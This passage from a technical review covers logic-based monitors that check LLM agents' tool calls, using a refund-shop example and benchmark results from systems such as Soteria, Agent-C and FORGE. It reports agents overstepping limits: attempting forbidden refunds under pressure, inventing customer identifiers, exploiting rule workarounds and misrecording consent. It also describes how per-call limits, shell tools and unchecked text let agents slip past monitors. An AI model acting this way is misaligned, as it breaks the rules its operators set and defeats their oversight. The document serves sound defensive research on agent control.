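A precondition can be true even when the monitor has no record showing it. If a manager has approved order 17 but the record hasn't arrived, `Poss(refund(17,150), s)` is true, and the monitor should still refuse the call. Lespérance, Levesque and colleagues (2000) point out that agents in most real applications have to find things out by sensing as they go, whereas classical planning assumes that everything relevant is known in advance.

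Scherl and Levesque brought knowledge into the situation calculus with one more fluent, `K(s1,s)`. In the notation that Son and Baral (2001) use, it means that `s1` is accessible from s: as far as the agent can tell in s, it might be in `s1`. To know something is for it to be true in all of these candidate situations:

```
Knows(φ,s) ≡ ∀s1 (K(s1,s) → φ[s1])
```

An ordinary action moves every candidate forward by one step. A sensing action changes only what the agent knows, by removing the candidates that are inconsistent with the result. The monitor may allow a call only if the call is possible in every candidate, so it can allow `refund(17,60)` but not `refund(17,150)` while the approvals database is down.

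In this account, whatever is known is true, because the real situation is always among the candidates. To keep it there, the monitor must include every history that contains events not yet reported to it. If managers can revoke approvals without going through the monitor, one of them may have done so a second ago, so the monitor never knows that approval is in force, only that it was at the last report. `Read(17,s)` is different because no action makes it false. A developer can therefore let the monitor store any fact that no hidden action can undo, but the monitor has to check every other fact as part of the payment itself.

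If reports can be wrong, the monitor needs degrees of belief. Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque (1999), in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, give each candidate situation a weight. The belief in a statement is the total weight of the candidates in which it is true, divided by the total weight of all candidates. They also separate what the agent intended from what happened when an action is unreliable. A robot that tries to move x metres performs `advance(x,y)`, where y is the actual distance, which the robot doesn't control. A refund could likewise become `refund(o,m,y)`, with m dollars requested and y dollars paid. *Reasoning about Discrete and Continuous Noisy Sensors and Effectors in Dynamical Systems* (2018) also covers continuous errors, such as the error in a returned parcel's measured weight.

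Suppose that 70 per cent of timed-out refunds go through. After a timeout on `refund(17,60)`, the belief that the refund was paid is 0.7. The monitor queries a copy of the database that contains only 75 per cent of completed payments this soon after the timeout, and finds no record of the refund. The weight of "paid but not yet visible" is 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175, and the weight of "not paid" is 0.3. The belief that the refund was paid drops to 0.175 / 0.475, or about 0.37. A retry without an idempotency key would therefore still have more than a one-in-three chance of paying the customer twice.

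A Golog program can then test beliefs instead of facts. For example, it can allow a refund only if the belief in the approval is above 0.99. *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2022) shows how such programs can go wrong. In its example, a robot looks for coffee with a sensor that gives a false positive 10 per cent of the time when the robot is one step away, but the robot's own model assumes the sensor is perfect. A single false reading can therefore make the robot certain that it has arrived. A monitor that assumes a faulty record is always correct has the same problem, and changing the belief threshold does not fix it. Checking such a program before deployment requires both the true action theory and the one the agent believes, and Liu and Lakemeyer prove that this verification problem is undecidable except in restricted cases.

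### When a classifier judges the precondition

Some preconditions have no database field. If the shop refunds only damaged items, the evidence for `Damaged(17)` may be a customer's photograph, and the shop may need a trained model to classify the photograph.

Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, measured a check of this kind for programs that operate desktop software. Before each action that changes something, a model takes the current screen, the action and its purpose as input and outputs "yes" or "no" for whether the action should run now. The software blocks the action if the probability of "no" reaches a threshold. A lower threshold stops more bad actions but also interrupts more good runs. Suh and colleagues set the threshold to limit interruptions, because they consider these worse than missed errors so long as separate safeguards are in place. For payments,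 a shop would set a lower threshold to catch more errors. It would also block a payment when the model outputs neither answer, whereas their design lets the action run.

To test the check, they started correct programs from unexpected screens, which produced 24 actions that it should have blocked:

| Model | Bad actions let through | Correct runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 17 of 24 (70.8%) | at most 8.4% |
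| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 of 24 (25.0%) | 9.4% to 25.0% |

With so few cases, the true rate behind the 25.0 per cent could plausibly lie anywhere between about 10 and 47 per cent.

When a precondition relies on a classifier, the developer can no longer prove that the agent never refunds an undamaged item. The developer can only measure an error rate, which applies only to cases like those in the test. If a customer may submit three photographs, each with an independent 25 per cent chance of fooling the classifier, the customer succeeds 58 per cent of the time. The price limit and the approval rule remain exact because neither mentions `Damaged`. A developer should therefore keep the classifier's verdict out of those conditions so that, for example, a convincing photograph cannot replace a manager's approval.

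### How errors add up

If 0.4 per cent of calls have a false precondition and the classifier passes a quarter of those, the error rate is 0.1 per cent per call. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one in n calls is `1 − 0.999^n`, which is about 2 per cent for 20 calls and 18 per cent for 200. A shop that handles 10,000 orders with 20 calls each should expect about 200 orders to have an error.

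Errors often aren't independent. Suh and colleagues describe programs in which one click registers late, leaving the program a step behind so that every later action hits the wrong target. Comparing a run in the real shop with a run in the model that the developer used for the proofs gives a bound that doesn't require independence.

Let ε be the largest probability, after any history on which the two runs agree, that the next step turns out differently in the shop and in the model. As long as the runs agree, the learned policy receives the same inputs in both, so it can be taken to make the same calls. A violation in the shop then requires either a violation in the model or some step at which the runs first differ. For each of the n steps, the probability that they first differ there is at most ε. Adding these up gives:

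```
Pr(violation in the shop within n steps)
    ≤ Pr(violation in the model within n steps) + n × ε
```

If the developer has proved the rule for the model, the first term on the right is zero. An error rate of 0.1 per cent then gives a bound of 2 per cent for 20 steps and 20 per cent for 200, slightly above the figures for independent errors. At 1,000 steps the bound reaches 100 per cent and is useless.

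The bound assumes that the number of steps has an upper limit, counting both tool calls and uncontrollable actions such as revocations and bank reversals. It also assumes that the history contains everything the policy receives, including customers' messages. Most importantly, ε has to hold for the calls that this policy makes in this shop. An error rate measured on a random sample of calls may be too low, because a learned policy can encounter the model's errors more often than a random sample would.

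The bound also covers only the chance that something goes wrong, not the amount of damage. If the approvals table is wrong for the whole of one run in a thousand, a run of 200 calls has a 0.1 per cent chance of trouble instead of 18 per cent, but in that bad run the agent may make many unapproved refunds in a row.

The same arithmetic is a reason to use fresh reads. If the monitor only predicts values, and each prediction has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of introducing a lasting error, the values it uses at the 200th call have an 18 per cent chance of being wrong. If it reads them afresh before each call with the same error rate, that chance is 0.1 per cent. Any of the 200 reads could still be wrong, but the error would not carry over to later calls.

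## Results of formal monitors on language-model agents

Several research groups have put logic-based monitors in front of language models and measured how often the monitored agents break rules and how often they still finish their tasks.

### Parts of an action theory in working systems

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents the most complete system so far, which combines preconditions for each tool, logical rules about the order of calls, and plans that a prover checks before the agent acts. Agent-C, the rule language and monitor from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, checks each call while the model is still writing it. FORGE, the monitor from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, uses rules in Datalog, a logic language first developed for database queries. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) attaches a precondition and a postcondition to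 each tool and stores what the agent has established so far. *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) uses a language model to write new conditions for each task in Prolog, another logic language.

| System | Conditions for a call | Effects of a call | Order of calls | Plan checked in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soteria | tool preconditions and policy rules | conditions on the returned result only | rules over the whole record | yes, by a prover |
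| Agent-C | rules about tool state and earlier calls | none; it queries the tools | rules about earlier calls | no |
| FORGE | Datalog rules | none; it records events | rules about which events influenced which | no |
| ToolGate | a precondition for each tool | updates to a stored state | only through the stored state | no |
| RefineAct | a precondition for each planned step | one new fact for each step | each step needs a fact from an earlier one | syntax only |

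None of the five monitors runs a full situation-calculus theory. Dantas and colleagues sort the specifications in their survey into temporal logic, planning languages such as PDDL, and principles in plain English, with no group for the situation calculus. The results below are therefore direct evidence about logic-based monitors but only indirect evidence about Golog-style specifications.

The five mostly lack successor-state axioms. Soteria's retail rules, for example, let the agent cancel an order if some earlier lookup returned the status "pending". If a refund shop wrote its approval rule in the same form, the rule would require that some earlier lookup of order 17 showed an approval. That condition stays true after the manager revokes the approval, even if a later lookup shows the revocation. The shop could add "and no later lookup shows otherwise", but someone would have to remember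 to add this to every such rule. The successor-state axiom for `Approved` handles revocation once, for all rules.

ToolGate comes closest to tracking effects, since it updates its stored state with each accepted result and leaves the rest of that state unchanged. But when a result fails the tool's postcondition, ToolGate discards it and doesn't update the state. If a refund went through but the tool returned an empty reply that failed the postcondition, the stored total would omit that refund.

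### Soteria's contracts, rules and plans

In Soteria, a language model drafts the formulas from the written policy and the tool descriptions. A person then goes through the policy clause by clause, corrects the drafts and adds what is missing. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 98 policy rules.

A *tool contract* consists of a precondition on a tool's inputs and a postcondition on its result. A policy rule is a first-order formula about the record of calls. In this notation, the refund shop's requirement that the agent look up an order before refunding it would be:

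```
∀c : refund  ∃c' : get_order  ( c' ≺ c  ∧  c'.o = c.o )
```

For every refund call c, there must be an earlier (`≺`) lookup call c' with the same order number. Rules can also require that an argument derive from the result of an earlier call, such as a refund amount from the reservation the agent looked up.

Each time the customer writes, the model drafts a plan for the rest of the task. The plan is a small program that calls tools and branches on their results, much like a Golog program without loops. Soteria translates it into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. Dafny tries to prove that every call meets its tool's precondition, that the plan can't get stuck halfway, and that every path through the plan satisfies the policy rules.

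For the policy rules, the translation includes a log of the calls made so far, and each rule must hold for the log at every point where the plan can end. He and colleagues give the example of an airline agent whose plan looks up a reservation, works out how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if the booking is at most 24 hours old. The airline also requires a check that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip. No path in the plan includes this check, so the log can end with a cancellation but no check, and the proof fails. The model then receives the name of the failed rule and drafts a new plan, with up to eight retries.

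The model's plans pass verification more often when it can build on ready-made plans for common procedures such as cancellations. On airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed with this help, compared with 38 of 60 without it. If no plan passes, Soteria uses the best partly verified one and warns the agent which rules remain unproved.

The agent sees the plan as a list of remaining steps but can depart from it, so a monitor checks every call against the contracts and rules. The monitor searches the record and doesn't use the prover, so the checks take very little time. After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and the remaining steps. The monitor checks only the next call, unlike a supervisor that avoids dead ends, so any foresight comes from the plan.

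### Soteria's results

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark with simulated customers, and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, which involve longer work with files, documents and a terminal. They compared it with four alternatives: the policy in the prompt alone, a language model that judges each call, and two rule-based monitors, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts. Soteria had no violations in its 828 runs. The highest conformance for any alternative, with any model on any benchmark, was 93.0 per cent.

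Safe success, in per cent, with the best alternative in brackets, was as follows:

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0 (50.0) | 35.1 (20.2) | 11.6 (2.3) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0 (36.0) | 45.6 (38.6) | 16.3 (2.3) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0 (30.0) | 56.1 (31.6) | 9.3 (4.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0 (56.0) | 90.4 (46.5) | 18.6 (11.6) |

These figures come from a single attempt at each task. He and colleagues also ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini and, to save money, allowed three planning retries instead of eight. Soteria then averaged 50.8 per cent and AgentSpec, which monitors without plans, 48.0 per cent. The confidence intervals overlap, so Soteria's advantage with that model could be due to chance.

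It is also unclear how much the plans contribute. On the airline tasks, verifying the plans raised safe success by 2 points for GPT-5.4-mini and not at all for Gemini 3 Flash. The ready-made procedures added 4 and 6 points respectively, and the monitor added 10 and 24. But the comparison has no version with the monitor and no plan, so we can't tell whether the monitor would do as well alone. AgentSpec is the closest substitute for that missing version because it enforced a translation of the same rules, but it still let some violations through.

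The largest gain in the table, 43.9 points for Opus on retail tasks, came more from Opus stopping early less often than from it breaking fewer rules. Without a guard, Opus made the change in only 57 per cent of the tasks that required one, and it handed 23 tasks to a human. In one of these, it found everything it needed for an exchange in eleven lookups but handed the task over without making the exchange. With a plan that named the next step, it made the required change every time.

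However, the unguarded Opus may have been unusually weak in this test. It completed 53.5 per cent of the retail tasks, including those with violations. The older Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.4 per cent without a monitor in FORGE's tests on the same benchmark. The two set-ups differ in several ways, and He and colleagues ran the models at low reasoning effort where that setting existed. The improvement would probably be smaller for a shop whose agent already completes most of its tasks.

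### What conformance figures measure

Soteria's monitor enforces the same rules that determine its conformance score. For most rules, a score of 100 per cent therefore confirms that the monitor's code works but provides no further evidence about safety. The exceptions are duties, which the monitor can't enforce by blocking actions, such as the Toolathlon rule that the agent must read a file back after writing it. Soteria requires verified plans to include this read and checks whether any were missed when the agent finishes, so the absence of violations of these rules is evidence about the agent's behaviour.

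While auditing their results, He and colleagues corrected some wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones. These changes improved the rules but also partly fitted them to the test tasks. On new tasks, conformance would probably still be close to 100 per cent, because the score counts only breaches of written rules.

None of the 98 rules requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before a change, and none adds up amounts over several calls, as the refund shop's 100-dollar rule does. The rules can also accept a workaround that, according to He and colleagues, the policy doesn't permit. In one unguarded run, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, because the airline allows cancellation in business class. Any earlier lookup that returned "business" satisfies the cancellation rule as printed, so an agent could upgrade the reservation, look it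 up again, check that the customer hasn't flown, and cancel with perfect conformance.

Safe success depends on the same rules, and this matters most on Toolathlon. Without a guard, Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks (30.2 per cent) but broke a rule in 8 of them, which left 5 safe successes. With Soteria it completed 8 (18.6 per cent), all without violations. Many of the Toolathlon rules are working habits, such as listing a directory before writing to it. Soteria therefore raises the number of good results from 5 to 8 for a user who cares about those habits, but lowers it from 13 to 8 for a user who only wants the finished file.

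RefineAct's results look quite different because a language model, rather than RefineAct's own rules, judged whether each run was safe. Batole and colleagues used ToolEmu, a benchmark in which another language model imitates the tools. Across 144 tasks, the share with a safety failure fell from 77 to 39 per cent, and the average helpfulness score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3.

One likely reason is that a language model writes RefineAct's conditions and nobody checks their meaning. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to transfer 500 dollars to Alice if the balance exceeds 1,000 dollars. The model plans to check the balance and then make the transfer, but the transfer's only precondition is that the balance is known, not that it exceeds 1,000 dollars. If the account held 800 dollars, the monitor would still allow the transfer after a confirmation step.

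RefineAct can also let an agent's last proposal go ahead if the agent fails to correct a blocked action in three attempts. The comparison between the two agents is also in doubt, because the paper names GPT-4o-mini as the model behind both in one place, but elsewhere names the stronger o1 as the model that carries out the actions. If only the guarded agent used o1, less of the improvement is due to the monitor.

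### The cost of blocking in completed tasks

In several tests, agents completed more tasks with a monitor than without one, even though a monitor only removes options. On τ-bench, an earlier version of the same customer-service benchmark, Agent-C raised safe success from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent for GPT-5 and from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On retail tasks, it raised safe success for the open-weight model Qwen3-32B from 25.5 to 53.3 per cent.

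Agent-C makes the model produce a replacement for a forbidden call. A solver checks whether adding the new call to the record of earlier ones would still satisfy the rules. If not, Agent-C returns to the model's output and makes the rejected version less likely. With open-weight models it can change a single argument this way, but with closed models it has to request a whole new call.

In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account and threatened to complain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund although its prompt forbade it. Under Agent-C, which checks the shop's records to see whether the two payment methods match, the agent declined the refund and passed the case to a person.

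FORGE also improved task success on τ²-bench. Averaged over three models and four trials per task, success rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent on the airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent on the retail tasks. The airline gain came from the 33 of 150 task-model combinations in which FORGE blocked at least one call, where success rose by 31.1 percentage points.

This is partly because the benchmark scores a task by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one. If the agent wrongly cancels a reservation, the task fails, so blocking the cancellation can make the task succeed. If the agent makes a correct change but skips a required check, the database still ends up right, so blocking the change can't help and may make the task fail. Toolathlon's rules about working habits are of this second kind.

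Strict rules can make an agent less useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails and documents, FORGE tested two sets of rules with the same GPT-4o agent. One set refuses consequential actions once the agent has read anything untrusted. The other checks where each argument of a tool call came from and whether the user asked for the action.

| Protection | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
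|---|---|---|
| Repeating the user's request after each batch of tool results | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| The same, with rules about arguments | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| The same, with rules about anything untrusted | 33.2% | 0.6% |

The lower two rows use the same monitor, so the 29-point difference comes from the stricter rules, which add almost no protection. Even with the more precise rules, the score is 21 points lower than with the prompt alone, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the damage a successful attack could do.

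ToolGate mostly checks whether a call makes sense. On MCP-Universe, a benchmark of realistic tools, it rejected 29.4 per cent of calls or their results, most often because the model had invented a value or the tool had returned nothing. With GPT-5.2, it completed an average of 57.0 per cent of the tasks, compared with 52.5 per cent without the preconditions and 46.2 per cent without the postconditions. Liu and colleagues measured task success, not policy violations, so their results are evidence that contracts make an agent more reliable but provide little evidence about permissions.

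Checking a rule adds almost no time or expense. FORGE's median decision on the airline tasks took less than a millisecond. Planning is more expensive. On airline tasks, Soteria raised the cost of a task with Opus from $0.32 to $0.80, because the model writes a new plan whenever the customer says something. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43 because the agent wasted fewer steps. RefineAct, which also has a model write a plan, increased the average time per task from 34 to 54 seconds.

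### Blocked actions and unsafe successes

The most pessimistic result is in *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which reports that a verifier intercepted up to 94 per cent of forbidden actions, but safe success stayed below 5 per cent in most settings. Dantas and colleagues call this the most significant empirical finding on enforcement.

Sah and colleagues ran two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. The verifier was the same model with a different prompt, not a formal monitor. It read each proposed action and either accepted it or returned it with a criticism. After three rejections in a row, the last proposal went ahead, which happened in only 28 of 1,980 runs. One version of the verifier's prompt gave general advice about correctness, and another added the policy's safety rules.

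Here is the safe success in each setting, in per cent, with all completed tasks in brackets:

| Model and tasks | No verifier | Verifier with general advice | Verifier with safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0 (22.7) | 0.7 (25.3) | 0.0 (23.3) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0 (21.2) | 0.0 (20.0) | 0.6 (21.5) |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7 (28.7) | 5.3 (26.0) | 4.7 (25.3) |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6 (4.9) | 4.4 (5.5) | 2.9 (5.5) |

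Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, so blocking didn't cause the low figures and may have raised them slightly. Adding a verifier hardly changed the total number of completed tasks, but agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Dantas and colleagues attribute the low rate of safe success to agents finding other unsafe routes after a block, but that can't be the main explanation because agents without a verifier did no better.

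The 94 per cent figure is harder to interpret. It comes from an audit of GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, which found invented or unsupported identifiers in 93.7 per cent of all runs. Even if every run without a verifier contained such an identifier, at least 90 per cent of the runs with a verifier did too. Sah and colleagues' discussion of how often this model recovered from a safety rejection in retail rests on only three cases. The verifier and the audit seem to have counted largely different things.

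The audit may also have been too strict, because its definition of a violation includes any identifier that doesn't come from the retrieved data. Read literally, this covers an email address that the customer has just typed to log in. But some of the violations were serious. In one run, a customer hesitated to give any personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this, and the agent completed the task.

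### Reconciling the results

Several differences could explain why Soteria did so much better, including the models used and how much guidance the agents received. Without any guard, Opus 4.6 had a safe success rate of 52.0 per cent on Soteria's airline tasks, while the two small models had almost no safe successes on theirs. After a monitor blocks a wrong action, the agent still has to find the right one. In the tests by Sah and colleagues, the agent failed to do this after nearly 85 per cent of interventions. Agents under RefineAct, which suggests the missing step, corrected themselves in 68 per cent of the cases where the monitor asked for a revision. Soteria's plans provide even more guidance.

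The type of checker also matters. In *VerAct*, Nguyen compared self-verification by language models against a separate symbolic check. Self-verification lowered performance by 41 per cent, mainly because the models confused the order of events (62.9 per cent) or made arithmetic mistakes (33.5 per cent). Applying a rule about a running total requires getting both right. With the symbolic check, agents succeeded in 80.1 per cent of 28,080 episodes and never broke a constraint. As with Soteria, the absence of violations depends on which constraints the developer wrote down.

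The scoring also differs, so the headline figures can't be compared directly. Sah and colleagues count a change without the customer's confirmation as a violation, and Soteria has no such rule. The lookup of John Doe would even count as authentication under Soteria's retail rules. They require a user lookup by email, or by name and postcode, that appears to succeed before the agent changes anything, but they don't require those details to come from the customer. That requirement would be hard to add because Soteria's rules refer only to tool calls and their results, not to the customer's messages.

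Sah and colleagues propose a deterministic check that every identifier appeared in an earlier tool result. For a customer-service agent, the check would also have to accept details from the customer's messages. FORGE records messages as well as calls, and one of its airline rules blocks a booking with luggage if the customer never asked for any. Such a rule needs software to interpret the customer's messages, so part of the decision again depends on that interpretation being correct.

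A useful next experiment would apply the audit by Sah and colleagues to Soteria's recorded runs, counting customers' messages as a legitimate source. If safe success stayed near 88 per cent for Opus on airline tasks, better models and better guidance would probably explain the gap. If it fell sharply, much of the gap would come from the choice of rules.

### How certain the findings are

Dantas and colleagues assessed nine main claims from their survey with GRADE, a system from medical research for rating how trustworthy a body of evidence is. Seven received the lowest rating, "Very Low", which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. One of the seven is the finding by Sah and colleagues, which rests on a single study with no independent replication.

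Dantas and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be low in 6 of the 38 underlying studies, moderate in 14 and high in 12. The other 6 made no empirical claim that they could rate. Reasons for a high rating included testing in only one domain and using a language model as the judge without a known right answer. RefineAct's failure rates depend on such a judge.

The survey's search ended in May 2026, before Soteria appeared. Soteria gives strong evidence that a monitor can block every call its rules forbid, because the result held in every run and the design explains it. Its evidence about task completion is much weaker, because it comes from one team, mostly from one attempt per task, and from rules that the team revised after seeing the results.

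## Harm through calls the specification permits

Permitted calls can do harm even when a monitor blocks every forbidden one. Some of this harm comes from wrong rules, such as a per-call refund limit that an agent can evade by splitting a refund across several calls, or from a recorded state that no longer matches the facts. Even with sensible rules and current records, a specification can have four other kinds of gap. A tool may be too general to describe in an axiom, the harm may depend on what a text means, a precondition may rely on what the agent itself reports, or an effect may occur through a system that has no monitor.

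*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly et al., 2026) gives a rough idea of how often permitted calls go wrong. It describes a monitor that checks calls against rules written in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs. In customer-service tests, the monitor let no forbidden call through. A language model then judged the finished runs against the full written policy and flagged 6.5 per cent of them, compared with 9.7 per cent without the monitor. An audit of the 88 flagged runs found that the judge had sometimes overlooked valid evidence, that some policy requirements were missing from the rules, and that some records of customer confirmations were wrong.

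### Tools too general for an axiom

Suppose the shop gives its refund agent another tool for searching delivery records, `run(c)`, which runs any command `c` on a server. The developer sets the tool's precondition to `True` and leaves it out of the axiom for `total`. A payout on order 17 fails, and an employee repays the customer by hand. The agent then finds and runs a maintenance script that resends failed payouts. The customer gets the money twice, and the monitor's total is wrong from then on.

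The agent's log contains the command but not what the command did. The payment ledger contains a payment with no matching `refund` call in the log, so comparing the two every night would reveal the discrepancy.

All proofs about the refund axioms rely on a simplification, because `refund(o,m)` is one action in the theory but several steps in the payment software. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2024), in *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*, extend a framework from 2017 that defines when such a simplification is safe. It uses two action theories, a high-level one with actions like `refund` and a low-level one with the detailed steps. A *refinement mapping* connects them. It gives each high-level action a program that carries it out, and each high-level fluent a low-level formula that defines it:

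```
refund(o,m)  ↦  Allowed(o,m)? ; ( pay_card(o,m) | pay_voucher(o,m) )
total(o)     ↦  card_paid(o) + voucher_paid(o)
```

Here `Allowed(o,m)` stands for the four conditions in the refund axiom. The high-level theory is a *sound abstraction* of the low-level one if every world that fits the low-level theory has a high-level counterpart that matches it action by action. Banihashemi and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to three conditions:

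- The low-level description of the initial situation implies the translated high-level description.
- After any sequence of completed high-level actions, the translated precondition of each action is true exactly when its program can run to the end.
- After any such sequence, running an action's program changes the translated fluents exactly as the high-level successor-state axioms predict.

The condition on preconditions fails if the developer leaves out the test `Allowed(o,m)?`, because the payment system would then carry out a 500-dollar refund that is impossible in the high-level theory. The implementation must therefore include the monitor's check. The condition on effects fails if the developer defines `total(o)` as `card_paid(o)` alone. A voucher refund would then leave the total at 0, so the agent could pay out 300 dollars in vouchers and another 100 dollars by card without approval.

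If the abstraction is sound, an invariant proved in the high-level theory also holds in the low-level theory at the points between high-level actions. Suppose the developer has proved that refunds never exceed the price. Any low-level run made up of completed high-level actions matches a permitted high-level history. The limit holds in that history and the two theories agree about the total, so the limit also holds in the low-level run. It may not hold partway through an action. If `pay_voucher` issued the voucher before recording it, the total would be too low between the two steps, so the monitor must not check another refund until the voucher is recorded.

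Software can do some of this work. In *Automatic Verification of Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning*, Cui, Kuang and Liu (2022) give a sufficient condition for a related notion of soundness, and their system verified it in seconds for seven planning domains. In *A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compute the high-level axioms from the low-level theory and the mapping. Their high-level language includes the integer addition needed to total refunds, but they restrict which programs may implement an action.

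None of this helps with `run(c)`. If the high-level theory includes `run` with no effect on `total`, the condition on effects fails, because some commands start payments. A correct axiom would have to give the effect of every possible command, but a command can run an arbitrary program, and because of the halting problem no general method can predict what such a program will do.

The developer could instead leave `run` out of the high-level theory. The abstraction may still be sound, but soundness concerns only executions made up of high-level actions. For monitoring, Banihashemi and colleagues also require every possible low-level history to be a complete or partial execution of some sequence of high-level actions. A shell violates this requirement because it can send a payment that isn't part of any `refund`.

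The best repair is to replace `run` with a narrow tool, such as `track(o)`, which only looks up a delivery. If the agent needs a shell, the shop can run it on an isolated machine with no access to payments, customer records or email. The machine's setup then ensures that running a command changes no fluent of the shop, so the short axiom is correct. Sankar and colleagues block tools whose effects they can't model, and these tools accounted for 13 per cent of the calls that their monitor stopped in tests with attacks. Doshi and colleagues prefer agents built for one task, because precise safety requirements are hard to state for a general-purpose agent.

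### Text that formulas can't interpret

After refunding 60 dollars on order 17, the agent emails the customer that the remaining 240 dollars will follow on Friday, though nobody has approved this. The specification permits the email because `handle` requires one at this point and the refund axioms place no condition on its text. The log contains a permitted call with the right order number at the right stage. Unless someone reads the emails or has software compare the amounts in them with `total`, the mistake will go unnoticed until the customer complains that the money did not arrive.

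Sankar and colleagues found that a monitor of tool calls does little against harmful text. In customer-service and travel tests, attacks whose harm lay in the agent's reply succeeded in 30.2 per cent of runs with the monitor and 41.0 per cent without it. Across all attacks given directly in the user's request, the monitor cut the success rate from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, although its rules let the agent read data but not change it.

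A second language model could read each email before it goes out. Doshi and colleagues object that it may miss sensitive details and may also block harmless messages. Because the check would sometimes be wrong, it could not give the shop a guarantee. Their alternatives include using approved templates, hiding unrelated data from the agent before it writes, and asking a person to confirm only certain emails, such as those to outside recipients.

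With a template, the choice that matters becomes something an axiom can cover. Suppose `send_notice(o,k)` replaces `send_email(o,x)`, where k is one of a few standard notices:

```
Poss(send_notice(o,k), s) ≡ (k = refund_sent → total(o,s) > 0)
```

The agent can no longer announce a refund that nobody has paid, and it can't promise another 240 dollars because the software fills in the amount from `total`. But it also can't answer unusual questions, so those must go to a person. Hiding data leaves the agent more flexible. An agent that has never received the address on order 18 can't copy it into an email about order 17, but it can still make promises.

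Other tools have the same problem. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* makes an exception for creating calendar events and requires only the user's consent, because its rules can't evaluate the event's title and time, which are the details that matter. The protection then depends on how the monitor determines that the user has consented.

### Preconditions the agent reports itself

Suppose the shop may pay a refund as a store voucher only if the customer agrees. The developer adds a tool, `record_consent(o)`, which the agent calls when the customer has agreed, and a fluent:

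```
Consented(o, do(a,s)) ≡ a = record_consent(o) ∨ Consented(o,s)
```

The customer with order 17 writes, "I'd rather have the money." The agent misreads this, calls `record_consent(17)` and issues a voucher. The precondition `Consented(17,s)` was true in the theory at that point, but only because the agent had made it true. An argument such as `customer_confirmed = true` has the same fault, since the agent sets its value. An auditor can see that no message of agreement came before the `record_consent` call only if the log includes the customer's messages.

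The repair is to track *provenance*, that is, to record where each fact and each argument came from. The monitor in *NOMOS* accepts facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, never from the agent's statements. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* doesn't let tool results establish consent, so a note in a database that says "the customer has agreed" isn't enough. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), customers can establish their own choices and consent, but not the facts that decide whether they are eligible. For the refund shop, this gives:

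| Fact | What establishes it | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| The customer agrees to a voucher | the customer's own message or click | the agent's statement, or text in a tool result |
| The customer paid 300 dollars | the shop's payment record | the customer's message |
| A manager has approved the refund | `approve(17)` from the manager's account | a customer's or agent's statement that the manager agreed |

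Consent also has to match the call. Sankar and colleagues tie each confirmation to one action with its exact arguments, to the state of the records at the time and to the details the customer was shown, so agreement to a 60-dollar voucher doesn't cover a 40-dollar one. In *NOMOS*, each attempt, even a failed one, uses up the consent, because an agent that keeps retrying can end up making a call the customer didn't approve. That risk doesn't arise when the monitor itself resends an identical call under the same identifier, so the monitor could accept the original consent for that retry.

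The specification can also permit a harmful call when a fact is missing. If the developer forbids vouchers for customers who have refused them, the monitor allows a voucher when it has no record of the customer's choice. Making consent a precondition blocks the voucher in that case, which is why *NOMOS* favors preconditions.

Provenance is harder to track when the model produces a new value. Suppose a customer who paid 120 dollars for an order asks for half of it back, and the agent requests a refund of 60 dollars, a number that appears in no message or record. *PACE* (2026) keeps a separate origin for each argument, but points out that labels can't follow a value through every transformation, because agents pass values through opaque steps. The language model is one such step. In an example from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, a user asks the agent to delete the largest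 file without naming it, so the monitor has to check that the agent's choice meets that criterion. A refund monitor could likewise check the amount by calculating half of 120 itself.

The monitor must also keep labels on stored data. If the agent can write notes on an order, and `get_order` later returns them, the monitor must still treat them as the agent's statements. Otherwise, if the agent writes that the customer agreed, the monitor will later treat that claim as a database record.

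A person or program has to decide whether a reply like "fine, whatever" counts as consent. The proofs by Sankar and colleagues don't cover this step from conversation to consent record. In their customer-service tests, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen, and some of the confirmations it produced were wrong. A real button showing the exact amount would avoid most of this ambiguity.

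### Effects through other systems

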